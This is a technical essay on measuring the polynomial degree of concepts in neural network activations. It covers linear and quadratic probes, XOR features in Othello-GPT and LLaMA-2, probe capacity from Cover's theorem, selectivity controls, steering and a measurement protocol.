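Before finding the linear probe, Nanda saw two possible explanations for the original result. The network might store the board nonlinearly, or it might store simpler features linearly, which the MLP probe then combined. Chris Olah predicted the linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original paper, expected the board to be stored nonlinearly.

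The evidence favours the second. Ownership suits the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each once the colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues also flipped discs in the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's directions to the activations. The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the new board, down from 2.72 without the edit. The original method, which adjusted activations step by step to change the MLP probe's answer, had an average of 0.12 errors.

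Later work supports the same account:

- *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for ownership also work on newly trained networks and on variants of the rules.
- *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and retrained it. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three answers, so there was no second linear copy.
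- Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the 192 directions, three for each square, can be built from one vector per square and one per label. They call their probe bilinear, but the activation enters it only once, so its degree is one.

The nonlinear encoding of "country" is real here. In principle, one could instead describe "country" as the XOR of "food or country" and "food without a country", which both have degree one because each has a single boundary along the food axis. But these substitutes are contrived, the network has to output "country" itself, and the layers on either side have a direction for it.

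Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and black and white are the natural labels for someone looking at an Othello board. A degree of two may mean that the network encodes a concept nonlinearly, or that the researcher chose the wrong concept. The degree alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to look for a simpler concept of degree one and test whether the network uses it.

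## How a network's layers lower the degree of a concept

In BlueDot's puzzle, "country" had degree two at one layer, but a linear probe could read it with 96% accuracy at the next. A layer can lower a concept's degree by computing the products that a polynomial probe would otherwise have to compute, and a single unit is enough to do this for XOR.

### One unit makes XOR linear

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the unit

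*h* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* and *b* are bits written as 0 and 1. The ReLU turns negative sums into 0, and this sum is positive only when both bits are on, so *h* is the AND of *a* and *b*. Subtracting it twice from *a* + *b* gives XOR:

| *a* | *b* | *h* | *a* + *b* − 2*h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the next layer has directions for *a*, *b* and *h*, a weighted sum of its coordinates recovers the last column, so XOR drops from degree two to degree one. Transformers make this easy because each layer adds its output to the activation it received instead of replacing it, so *a* and *b* remain available. The same unit also makes every other yes-or-no function of the two bits linear, since each is a weighted sum of *a*, *b*, *h* and a constant.

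The formula tolerates some noise. As *a* + *b* goes from 0 to 2, the score rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and it stays above ½ as long as the sum is between 0.5 and 1.5. The errors in the two bits can therefore add up to almost ½. But the next layer may be unable to combine *a* and *b* even if linear probes separate each of them perfectly. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the gap between positive and negative examples is small enough, there may be no ReLU layer that makes the AND of two concepts linear. They therefore require a readout of each concept that is always within a small error ε of 0 or 1. Even when two pairs of concepts all have degree one and perfect probe accuracy, the next layer may be able to combine only one pair.

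Successive layers can lower a high degree in steps. If a layer adds only the products of every pair of bits to the representation, a concept of degree *k* drops to degree *k*/2, rounded up, because a product of *k* bits is also a product of *k*/2 pairs. The parity of eight bits would go from degree eight to four, two and one over three layers. ReLU units can also combine more than two bits. For example, ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2) is the AND of three bits, and one hidden layer of the right units makes parity linear, as in the threshold network for parity.

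### How many combinations one layer can compute

A layer with one unit per pair would need 499,500 units to compute every AND of two features out of 1,000. Hänni and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if only a few features are active at a time. They connect each unit to a random subset of the features and set its threshold so that it responds when at least two of them are on. To read "*a* and *b*", one averages all the units that connect to both. Other active features will set off some of these units, but averaging over many units keeps the error small.

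For *m* features, the required number of units grows only like a power of log *m* if each feature has its own coordinate, and roughly like √*m* if the features already share dimensions. These rates are of little use at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the power is eight, and that (log₂ *m*)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. That is less than the 500 billion possible pairs, but far more than the number of units in any real layer.

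Even a layer with random weights can lower the degree of "*a* and *b*". When only one of the two bits is on, a unit's average output doesn't depend on whether its weights for *a* and *b* have the same sign. When both are on, weights of the same sign add up and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the same-sign units respond more strongly on average. The total output of the same-sign units minus that of the others is therefore close to zero unless both bits are on. Hänni and colleagues prove that this works for every pair at once in a wide enough random layer. A linear probe can thus succeed on "*a* and *b*" even if computing it would not have lowered the training loss.

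*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a much stricter limit. A network with *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, although it can store exponentially many. To be able to output any list of *d* ANDs in any order, a network has to specify that order in its weights. This takes about *d* log *d* bits, but a layer of *n* neurons has only about *n*² weights. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is around 1.4 million features, ignoring constant factors.

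Shi and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. In the construction for all pairs, the set of outputs is fixed, and whoever builds the readout supplies the information about which pair to read, as with a probe. I therefore expect that a probe can read many more combinations than the network itself could route to particular places and use.

The number of dimensions in a layer also limits what linear probes can read from it. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a layer needs at least 2^(*n*/2) dimensions for linear probes to read the XOR of every subset of *n* features. A layer with 5,120 dimensions therefore has too few for 25 features.

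### What training finds

Whether training finds such circuits depends on the task. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 ReLU units to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. In the solution, every unit contributed to every output. Each unit gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs *a* and *b* there are then four groups of units. Group A has the positive weight on both inputs, B₁ only on *a*, B₂ only on *b*, and C on neither. If we ignore the other inputs and add a bias of 0.05, their outputs are:

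| *a* | *b* | A | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND is 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂). The four columns are linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can also give every other function of the two inputs. For example, XOR is 20/3 × (B₁ + B₂ − 2C). Training rewarded only ANDs, but it also made XOR linear.

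When ten or more inputs were active at a time, the circuit broke down and training began to favour poorer solutions, such as approximating the AND by 0.4(*a* + *b*). The solution a network learns also depends on how errors are penalised. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Under the usual squared error, the network applied the ReLU to half the features and ignored the rest. When the penalty grew with the fourth power of the error, the network shared units between features, using five to seven for each.

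### XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2

In January 2024, Sam Marks tested whether a large language model also makes XORs linear when they have no obvious use. He expected it wouldn't. He took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

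The probes detected "starts with Alice XOR contains the word *not*" almost perfectly, even after Marks subtracted the average activation from the negated and unnegated statements separately. This subtraction stops a linear probe from detecting "contains *not*" itself. He got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". But when he shuffled the model's weights, the probe for the XOR of the name and "not" did no better than the 75% that a probe can get by computing OR.

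Readers raised several doubts. Marks had about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit any labels on the training set. The training and test sets also weren't independent. If a small dataset has as many true statements about India as false ones, and the training set happens to get more true than false, the test set must get more false than true. A probe that learns "India means true" will then do worse than chance on the test set, and some of Marks's probes scored below 50%.

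Neither problem explains the main result. Overfitting doesn't produce near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements, and the dependence between the two sets tends to lower scores. Memorising cities would also lower scores, because a statement and its negation have the same name in front and therefore opposite XOR labels.

In a larger test, another researcher added the same two names to 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed a different model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Accuracy was above 90% for each feature alone, but at most about 75% for the XOR. The OR rule would already score about 70% if the probe read the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, so there was little sign of the XOR. Someone else reported that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70m passed 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. The evidence that language models make arbitrary XORs linear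 therefore comes mostly from one model and short, uniform texts.

### Use, by-product or interference?

One explanation is that the XORs are useful. This is clearly true of one of Marks's examples, the XOR of "contains *not*" and "is true", which indicates whether the city really is in the named country. A model must determine this before it can evaluate the negated statement, so the XOR is arguably the basic feature and truth the derived one. It is harder to think of a use for "true XOR banana", although early layers might compute many combinations before the model has determined which will matter.

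Marks favored a different explanation, that the XOR is a by-product of other useful features. For example, a model might have a feature for Michael Jordan, which is the AND of "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan". That feature would make their XOR linear too. No single feature does this for "Alice" and "not", but many features could each correlate slightly with a combination of the two, and a probe could add up their signals. This explanation fits the failure with shuffled weights, since a shuffled model has no useful features. But the probe would need either a great many such features or very clean ones to reach near-perfect accuracy.

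Interference between features may be enough. If the same attention heads carry information about both *a* and *b*, they may write *a* slightly differently when *b* is present. The activation is then

*a* *W*₁ + *b* *W*₂ + *ab* *D*

where *D* is the difference that *b* makes to how the layer stores *a*. Even if *D* is short, it contains the product that XOR needs. Hänni and colleagues suggest a related account, in which the nonlinear layers make combinations readable that the model never uses.

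The shuffled model seems to count against this, because random layers should also make ANDs readable. But the theorem assumes that only a few features are active and that they are equally strong. In a small simulation with random ReLU layers, where every input was always +1 or −1, XORs were readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Strength probably matters too. If *a* and *b* each shift a unit's input by a small amount δ, and the other inputs vary smoothly, each feature changes the average output by an amount proportional to δ, but their product term is proportional to δ². In a shuffled model, the signal for "Alice" may be faint by the final full stop, and XORs involving it would then be fainter still. By the same reasoning, three-way XORs are proportional to δ³, so interference should produce far fewer that a probe can read.

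I think interference is the most plausible explanation for the pairs with no apparent use, but no published experiment distinguishes it from the by-product account. It is easier to test whether the model uses an XOR, because if it does, changing the activation along the XOR's direction should predictably change the model's output.

### Why probes still transfer

If XORs are as prominent as basic features, linear probes have a serious problem. Suppose we train a probe for *a* on texts where *b* is always off. On those texts, *a* XOR *b* is identical to *a*, so the probe uses both directions. When *b* is on, the XOR is the opposite of *a*, so its direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

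Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the activation moves by ±*A* along one and ±*X* along the other. A probe along the difference between the class averages gives scores of ±(*A*² + *X*²) in training and ±(*A*² − *X*²) once *b* is on. If *X* = *A*, the scores are all zero and the probe is useless. The probe keeps 60% of its margin if *X* is half of *A*, and 88% if *X* is a quarter of *A*.

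In practice, probes often transfer. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Marks and Max Tegmark in which a linear probe for truth worked across a range of topics and datasets. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, a truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements. It transferred much less well from unnegated statements to negated ones, as we would expect if "the city is in that country" is a prominent feature in its own right. Successful transfer shows only that XORs are weaker than the basic features, not that they are absent. This is consistent with the principal components, where "contains *not*" appeared along the first and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

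A network can represent a simple feature more strongly than a complex one even when training rewards both equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on 32-bit inputs to output the value of one bit and the parity of four others. It learned both perfectly. Both answers must have degree one at the last hidden layer, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, but the single bit still accounted for far more of the variation in those activations. Along the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on that bit.

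The gap exists partly because the network learned the easier feature first. Training it on parity first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a complex feature in more ways than a simple one. For example, it can compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "one without the other, or the reverse", and these leave different intermediate results in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the harder feature first and also counted the variation due to every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), argues that these multiple solutions spread a nonlinear feature over more dimensions, so less of the variation belongs to the feature itself.

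Newgas gives another reason for XORs to have little effect on probes. In the trained AND network, reading XOR takes larger weights than reading *a*, and the usual penalty on large weights therefore favours *a*. Going by the typical values above, with 75% of the weights positive, the sum of squared weights is about 12 times as large for XOR. (Newgas notes that the preference can reverse for some settings if the penalty is on the absolute values of the weights.)

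A probe doesn't have to choose one or the other, however, so it is worth working out what it would learn. I fitted the widest-margin probe to the two cases with *b* off in the table of four groups, and scaled it so that they score 0 and 1:

| *a* | *b* | Score | Answer with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1.35 | yes |

All four answers are right, but the third is very close to the threshold. A little noise from the other inputs would make the probe wrong on many of those cases, although its ranking among the texts where *b* is on would stay good. So a probe can keep a high AUC on new data and still lose accuracy. Training on texts with both values of *b* would avoid this, but that is possible only for features someone has thought of.

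### Two-way and three-way XORs in newer models

No direct test of arbitrary two-way or three-way XORs in language models appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier account of Newgas's experiment, says there is only indirect evidence for such circuits in real language models.

The closest recent work is by Lee and Kondor, who used the older Pythia models. Their degrees for XOR and three-way parity don't settle whether layers lower a concept's degree, because the polynomials' only inputs were the scores of probes for the basic features. They also tested a three-way combination, the XOR of subject–verb agreement and past tense. The AUC was between 0.61 and 0.64 for a linear probe on the scores and about 0.80 with a single product. But the two words in each pair came from different sentences, so the model never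 processed them together and could not compute their XOR.

A direct test would be to train linear probes on whole activations from texts that contain all the features, with every combination equally common. For two features, AUC is a better measure than accuracy, since the OR rule reaches 75% accuracy but an AUC of only 0.5. For three features, a probe can reach 75% accuracy using only the basic features, by predicting yes when at most one of them is on. If it also has access to their pairwise XORs, it can get seven of the eight combinations right. Only accuracy above 87.5% would show that the layer had made the three-way XOR itself linear.

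## Telling the network's structure from the probe's own power

The main practical objection to nonlinear probes is that the more a probe can compute for itself, the less its success reveals about the network. For example, if a layer stores two features along separate directions, a quadratic probe can read their XOR even if the network never combines them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations lose no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples, but that is a separate problem and easier to measure.

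### How many labellings a probe can fit

In the 1960s Thomas Cover studied how many ways a linear classifier can divide a set of points. *N* points have 2ᴺ yes-or-no labellings. Suppose the classifier has *m* adjustable coefficients, including the threshold, and the points are in general position (for a line in the plane, this means that no three points lie on one line). Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of labellings it can reproduce as

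*C*(*N*, *m*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *m*−1)]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) sets out the proof, which adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points gives at least one separable labelling of the new set. It gives two if a surface that produces it can also pass through the new point, because shifting that surface slightly puts the point on either side. Requiring the surface to pass through the new point leaves one fewer free coefficient, so *C*(*N*, *m* − 1) of the old labellings give two. Therefore *C*(*N* + 1, *m*) = *C*(*N*, *m*) + *C*(*N*, *m* − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

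For a line and the four corners of a square, *m* is 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two are XOR and its negation.

When *N* is no larger than *m*, the formula gives 2ᴺ, the number of all possible labellings. A linear probe in *D* dimensions has *D* + 1 coefficients, so it can fit any labels on *D* + 1 points. Cover extended the result to polynomials by treating each monomial as a coordinate, which makes *m* the number of coefficients. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, *m* is 769 at degree one, 296,065 at degree two and about 76 million at degree three.

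A probe can fit exactly half of all labellings when *N* = 2*m*, and this fraction falls sharply around that point. A linear probe can fit 99.99% of the labellings of 1,400 activations from GPT-2 small, but fewer than one in 20,000 of the labellings of 1,700. Perfect training accuracy is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern when *N* is well above 2*m*, but no evidence when *N* is below *m*. For a full quadratic probe, 2*m* is more than 592,000 examples.

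Testing a probe on held-out data exposes most of these false successes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 591 MLP probes that put the right answer among their top ten guesses for at least 95% of the training examples. On held-out examples, 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 did so at least half the time.

Cover also asked when the training data determine the label of a new point. A point is ambiguous if two surfaces both fit the training data but disagree about its label. For a labeling chosen at random from the separable ones, his formulas imply that when *m* is large, nearly every new point is ambiguous with up to 2*m* training examples, half are with 3*m*, and a tenth are with 11*m*. Real activations tend to cluster by class, which Cover's analysis doesn't include, so a probe usually needs fewer examples than these figures suggest.

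### Random labels that carry over to new data

Held-out accuracy can fail to reveal that a probe has memorised its training labels, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe for parts of speech could identify the word "dog" from its activation and output the label "noun" it was trained on, even if the activation contained nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, labelled each occurrence with it regardless of context, and trained an identical probe on these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, on parts of speech and on a second task, finding the word that each word depends on:

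| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

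For parts of speech, the larger MLP gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. The 0.1-point gain is not good evidence that the network encodes parts of speech nonlinearly.

The bilinear probe multiplies coordinates of one word's activation by coordinates of another's, so it has degree two. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, more than doubled its selectivity without changing its degree. A probe's power to memorise therefore depends on how one trains it as well as on its degree. (Dropout did little for the MLPs, whereas fewer hidden units, a penalty on large weights or, for parts of speech, less training data did help.)

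Selectivity subtracts what a probe could memorise, which may be far more than it memorised on the real task. On the dependency task, the MLP was 3.3 points more accurate than the plain bilinear probe on new sentences, and the MLP's low selectivity doesn't prove that this gain was spurious. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is little like language, because its ideal solution is pure memorisation. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task.

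The control score also depends on the network. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, accuracy fell substantially, even though the labels were just as arbitrary. A trained network makes words easy to identify, which helps a probe memorise their labels. For the same reason, selectivity can be negative for a concept that the network encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative values for two properties of a word's place in the sentence's dependency tree, and attributed them to word identity being easier to read than the true labels.

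It is often better to remove the shortcut. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) put different words in the training and test sets, so recalling a word's label could not help. When a shortcut can't be removed, the control should reproduce it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied states at successive positions in a model's reasoning, where later states succeeded less often. One of its controls shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

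### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied selectivity to 25 models, from BERT to models with eight billion parameters, in six languages. At each layer they trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with 64 hidden units to predict a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). For English text in BERT-Base, selectivity by depth was:

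| Property and probe | First layer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, linear | 0.348 | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
| Inflection, MLP | 0.139 | 0.307 | 0.416 | 0.505 | 0.536 |
| Lexeme, linear | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| Lexeme, MLP | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.068 |

Linear selectivity for inflection nearly doubles with depth, almost entirely because the linear probe's accuracy on the control task falls from 0.586 to 0.342. Its accuracy on the real labels rises only from 0.934 to 0.951. The later layers make it harder to tell which word is present, but they encode inflection only slightly better.

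Li and Subramani subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's and find that the gap is negative for most models and layers. They conclude that the MLP's extra capacity tends to capture spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. Splitting selectivity into its two parts, here at the middle layer, suggests a weaker conclusion:

| Model and property | Linear, real | MLP, real | Linear, control | MLP, control | Gap |
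|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, inflection | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.421 | 0.567 | −0.140 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.492 | 0.563 | −0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, inflection | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.370 | 0.309 | +0.058 |
| BERT-Base, lexeme | 0.665 | 0.808 | 0.531 | 0.739 | −0.065 |

For inflection, the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, so the gap mostly measures which one memorises better. This is true even of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the few exceptions with a positive gap. The gap is positive there because the MLP was worse at learning random labels, not because it found more information about inflection. Perhaps this is because some activations in that model reach about 8,000, which can make an MLP hard to train.

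For lexemes, the MLP gained 14 points on the real labels, and its gap is negative only because it gained 21 on the control task. But the two tasks are very similar, since a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label. We would therefore expect low selectivity even if the network stored every lexeme perfectly, and the 14 points could reflect a real nonlinear code for word identity.

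Inflection is clearly close to degree one in these models, because linear probes leave little room for improvement. The negative gaps add little to that evidence, and they don't establish that lexemes are also represented linearly. An MLP with 64 hidden units is a poor test anyway, since it identified 7.5% of lexemes at the last layer of GPT-2 small, while the linear probe identified 53%.

### Does steering reveal nonlinear information?

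Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. The usual vector is the average activation for one answer minus the average for the others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tried to predict which concepts and layers this works for. One of its measures was the gap between an MLP and a linear readout.

The linear readout was the logit lens, which applies the network's output matrix to an earlier layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the MLP probe recovered the right answer to every geography prompt at its best layer, while the logit lens never exceeded 28%. At layer 15, the MLP probe scored above 70% on all five types of question tested, the logit lens scored zero, and steering had no effect. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five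 models.

This gap can be large even for a concept of degree one, and that seems to have happened here, at least in part. An ordinary trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

The study also doesn't show whether networks use nonlinear information. A steering vector built from averages could hardly work on a concept like "country" in BlueDot's puzzle, because the two classes have almost the same average, yet that network did use the concept. The paper suggests that amplifying a sparse autoencoder's feature might work where ordinary steering fails, but it doesn't test this. Amplifying a feature also adds a vector, so success would be evidence that the concept had a direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the opposite case, in which vectors steer a model although the logit lens can't decode the answer.

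### When almost every concept scores 99%

Even a reliable linear probe can be useless for comparing concepts. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained linear probes on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, to recognise 164 elements of Python. For example, the probes had to distinguish prompts where "for" begins a loop from prompts where the same word appears in a string, a comment or a name. The test prompts used different core pieces of code from the training prompts.

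On the trained model, 145 to 148 of the 164 probes were at least 99% accurate, depending on the stage of training. The median accuracy was 99.8% at the earliest stage tested and 99.9% later, and the lowest was 90.2%. On the same architecture with random weights, the median was 65.3% and no probe reached 99%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50%. The high scores therefore reflect something the network learned.

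With a margin of one percentage point, the definition with a tolerance gives degree one to every concept that a linear probe classifies with at least 99% accuracy, since no other probe can exceed 100%. About nine tenths of these Python concepts would therefore tie in a ranking by degree. A smaller margin wouldn't help much, because each concept had at most 2,880 prompts, and the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% is only about three of them. AUC was also near its maximum, as was accuracy on the harder task of telling apart two grammatical uses of the same word.

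This isn't surprising for concepts that a model needs to predict the next piece of code. Ranking these concepts would require a finer measure, such as how many examples a linear probe needs to reach a given accuracy, or how widely it separates the classes. Degree is more useful for concepts on which a linear probe clearly fails.

### How far a degree limit answers the objection

When a wide MLP probe succeeds, it is hard to tell how much of the computation happened in the probe rather than in the network. A quadratic probe's contribution is clearer because it can only add up weighted coordinates and products of two coordinates. If it reads an XOR that a linear probe can't, it did so by multiplying pairs of the layer's coordinates. Degree measures this extra computation, so the result includes how much the probe contributed.

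Limiting a probe's degree does less to prevent memorisation. In 4,096 dimensions, a full quadratic probe has 16 times as many coefficients as an MLP with 128 hidden units. Restricting the quadratic probe's rank or penalising large weights can offset this. One could adjust the rank or the penalty until the linear and quadratic probes do equally well on a control task. If the quadratic probe still did better on the real labels, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

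Neither measure shows that the network uses the concept. A quadratic probe for the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT could pass every control, even though the network's computation uses whose disc it is rather than its colour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable (one that plays a definite part in the model's computation) in a nonlinear form.

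To find out, one has to change the activations and observe the network's output. Li and Subramani shifted activations from one inflection towards another, which changed their probe's answer in at least 98% of cases for most models, but they did not test the effect on the network's behaviour. Wilam set to zero the neurons that responded most strongly to a concept, relative to their usual variation, and found that this raised the network's own prediction error more than zeroing equally many random neurons did. By the end of the main training run, the median difference was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by about a third, at positions where grammar determines that token.

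For a concept of degree two, the fitted polynomial suggests what to change. If it is a product of two features *a* and *b*, one can reverse each alone and then both together. If the network relies only on the product, either single reversal should have the same effect, and the double reversal should restore the original output. If the network uses *a* and *b* separately, the double reversal should usually change the output too. If the polynomial describes a closed region, one can move activations into and out of it, as one solver did for "country".

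Interventions also need limits and controls. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* used unrestricted maps to match algorithms to random networks. Those maps also worked on new inputs, so held-out data alone would not have exposed the problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs a concept. Another copy of the concept may survive, and a newly trained probe can look for it.

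### A protocol for measuring degree

1. Collect inputs in which the simpler features that might make up the concept occur in every combination, equally often if possible. Split them into training, validation and test sets that share no words, templates or topics a probe could memorise.
2. At each degree, refit all the weights and tune the rank and the penalty on the validation set. Report test accuracy, AUC and the number of coefficients, along with the best score from an MLP or Gaussian kernel probe as an estimate of the ceiling.
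3. Repeat every fit with random labels. If labels shuffled one by one give a test score above chance, information is leaking between the sets. Also assign random labels by word or template and test on new examples of the same words or templates, to see how much the probe can memorise at each degree.
4. Repeat every fit on the same architecture with random weights. If the accuracy-by-degree curve looks the same, training did not create the structure.
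5. Draw learning curves by refitting with a quarter, half and all of the training examples. If the quadratic probe is still improving at the end, its score is only a lower limit, and the concept's degree remains open.
6. Vary the random seed for the data split, the probe's starting weights and the shuffled labels, and use several separately trained networks if they exist. *Refit the Probe* used ten shuffles across three networks. Accept a higher degree only if its advantage is clearly larger than the variation between runs.
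7. Change the activations along the directions in the fitted polynomial and measure the network's own output. Compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions, and check that unrelated outputs stay the same. If the edit removes the concept, train new probes at every degree to see whether any of it is left.

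## What rising degree costs when many concepts must be detected

Measuring the degree of one labelled concept is manageable, but monitoring a language model for thousands of concepts, or looking for concepts that nobody has named yet, is harder. Probes of higher degree need more labelled examples, have more combinations to search through, and take more computation on every input. These requirements grow at very different rates, and the search for unlabelled concepts usually becomes impossible first.

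### Labelled examples

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points on which the family can produce every possible labelling. For polynomial probes it equals the number of coefficients, *m*. Cover's count shows that such probes can fit any labels on *m* points in general position. They cannot do so on any *m* + 1 points. If we write each point as the list of its *m* monomials, the *m* + 1 lists are linearly dependent, so some weights, not all zero, make their weighted sum zero. A probe's score is a linear combination of the monomials, so the same weighted sum of its scores is also zero. But the sum would be positive if every point with a nonzero weight had a score of the same sign as its weight, so no probe can produce that labelling.

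Linear classifiers in *n* dimensions have a VC dimension of *n* + 1. At degree *d*, the VC dimension grows like *n*ᵈ, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that the standard learning algorithm, which treats every monomial as a coordinate, takes time *n*^*O*(*d*). For binary inputs, *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) bounds the VC dimension by the number of products of at most *d* different bits.

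About *m*/ε examples are enough to bring the error below ε for any distribution of inputs, and the worst distributions require about that many. For an error of 10% in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is about 8,000 examples at degree one, 3 million at degree two and 760 million at degree three, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The same texts can be used for every concept. A guarantee for 1,000 concepts at once requires only slightly more texts than a guarantee for one, but each text then needs 1,000 labels.

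Real data rarely require this much. The quadratic probe for "country" in BlueDot's puzzle did well with only 45 coefficients, because most of the relevant variation lay in eight dimensions. Limiting a probe's rank also reduces the number of weights. A quadratic probe on GPT-2 small with a single square has about 1,500 weights instead of 296,065, and its VC dimension falls roughly in proportion.

The saving is largest when only a few products matter. Suppose a concept is the XOR of two unknown features out of 10,000, and each feature is on half the time, independently of the others. A wrong pair agrees with each label with probability ½. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong pairs that still fit every label is 50 million divided by 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. So 40 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the pair, even though a full quadratic probe on these features would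 have 50 million coefficients.

Features in language are usually off, however, so informative examples are rare. If each feature is on in 1% of texts, two independent features occur together in one text in 10,000, and three occur together in one in a million. A researcher would probably have to write or select the texts that distinguish an XOR from an OR.

### Searching through combinations

Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, 167 billion triples and 416 trillion sets of four. A computer that makes ten trillion comparisons a second can check every triple against 1,000 examples labelled for the concept in 17 seconds. Checking every set of four takes 12 hours, and checking every set of five takes more than two years.

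Without labels, someone has to judge whether each combination means anything. At ten seconds each, judging every pair would take 16 years without a break, and judging every triple would take about 53,000 years. An unlabelled search through every combination is therefore impractical even at degree two or three, unless another method first narrows the list.

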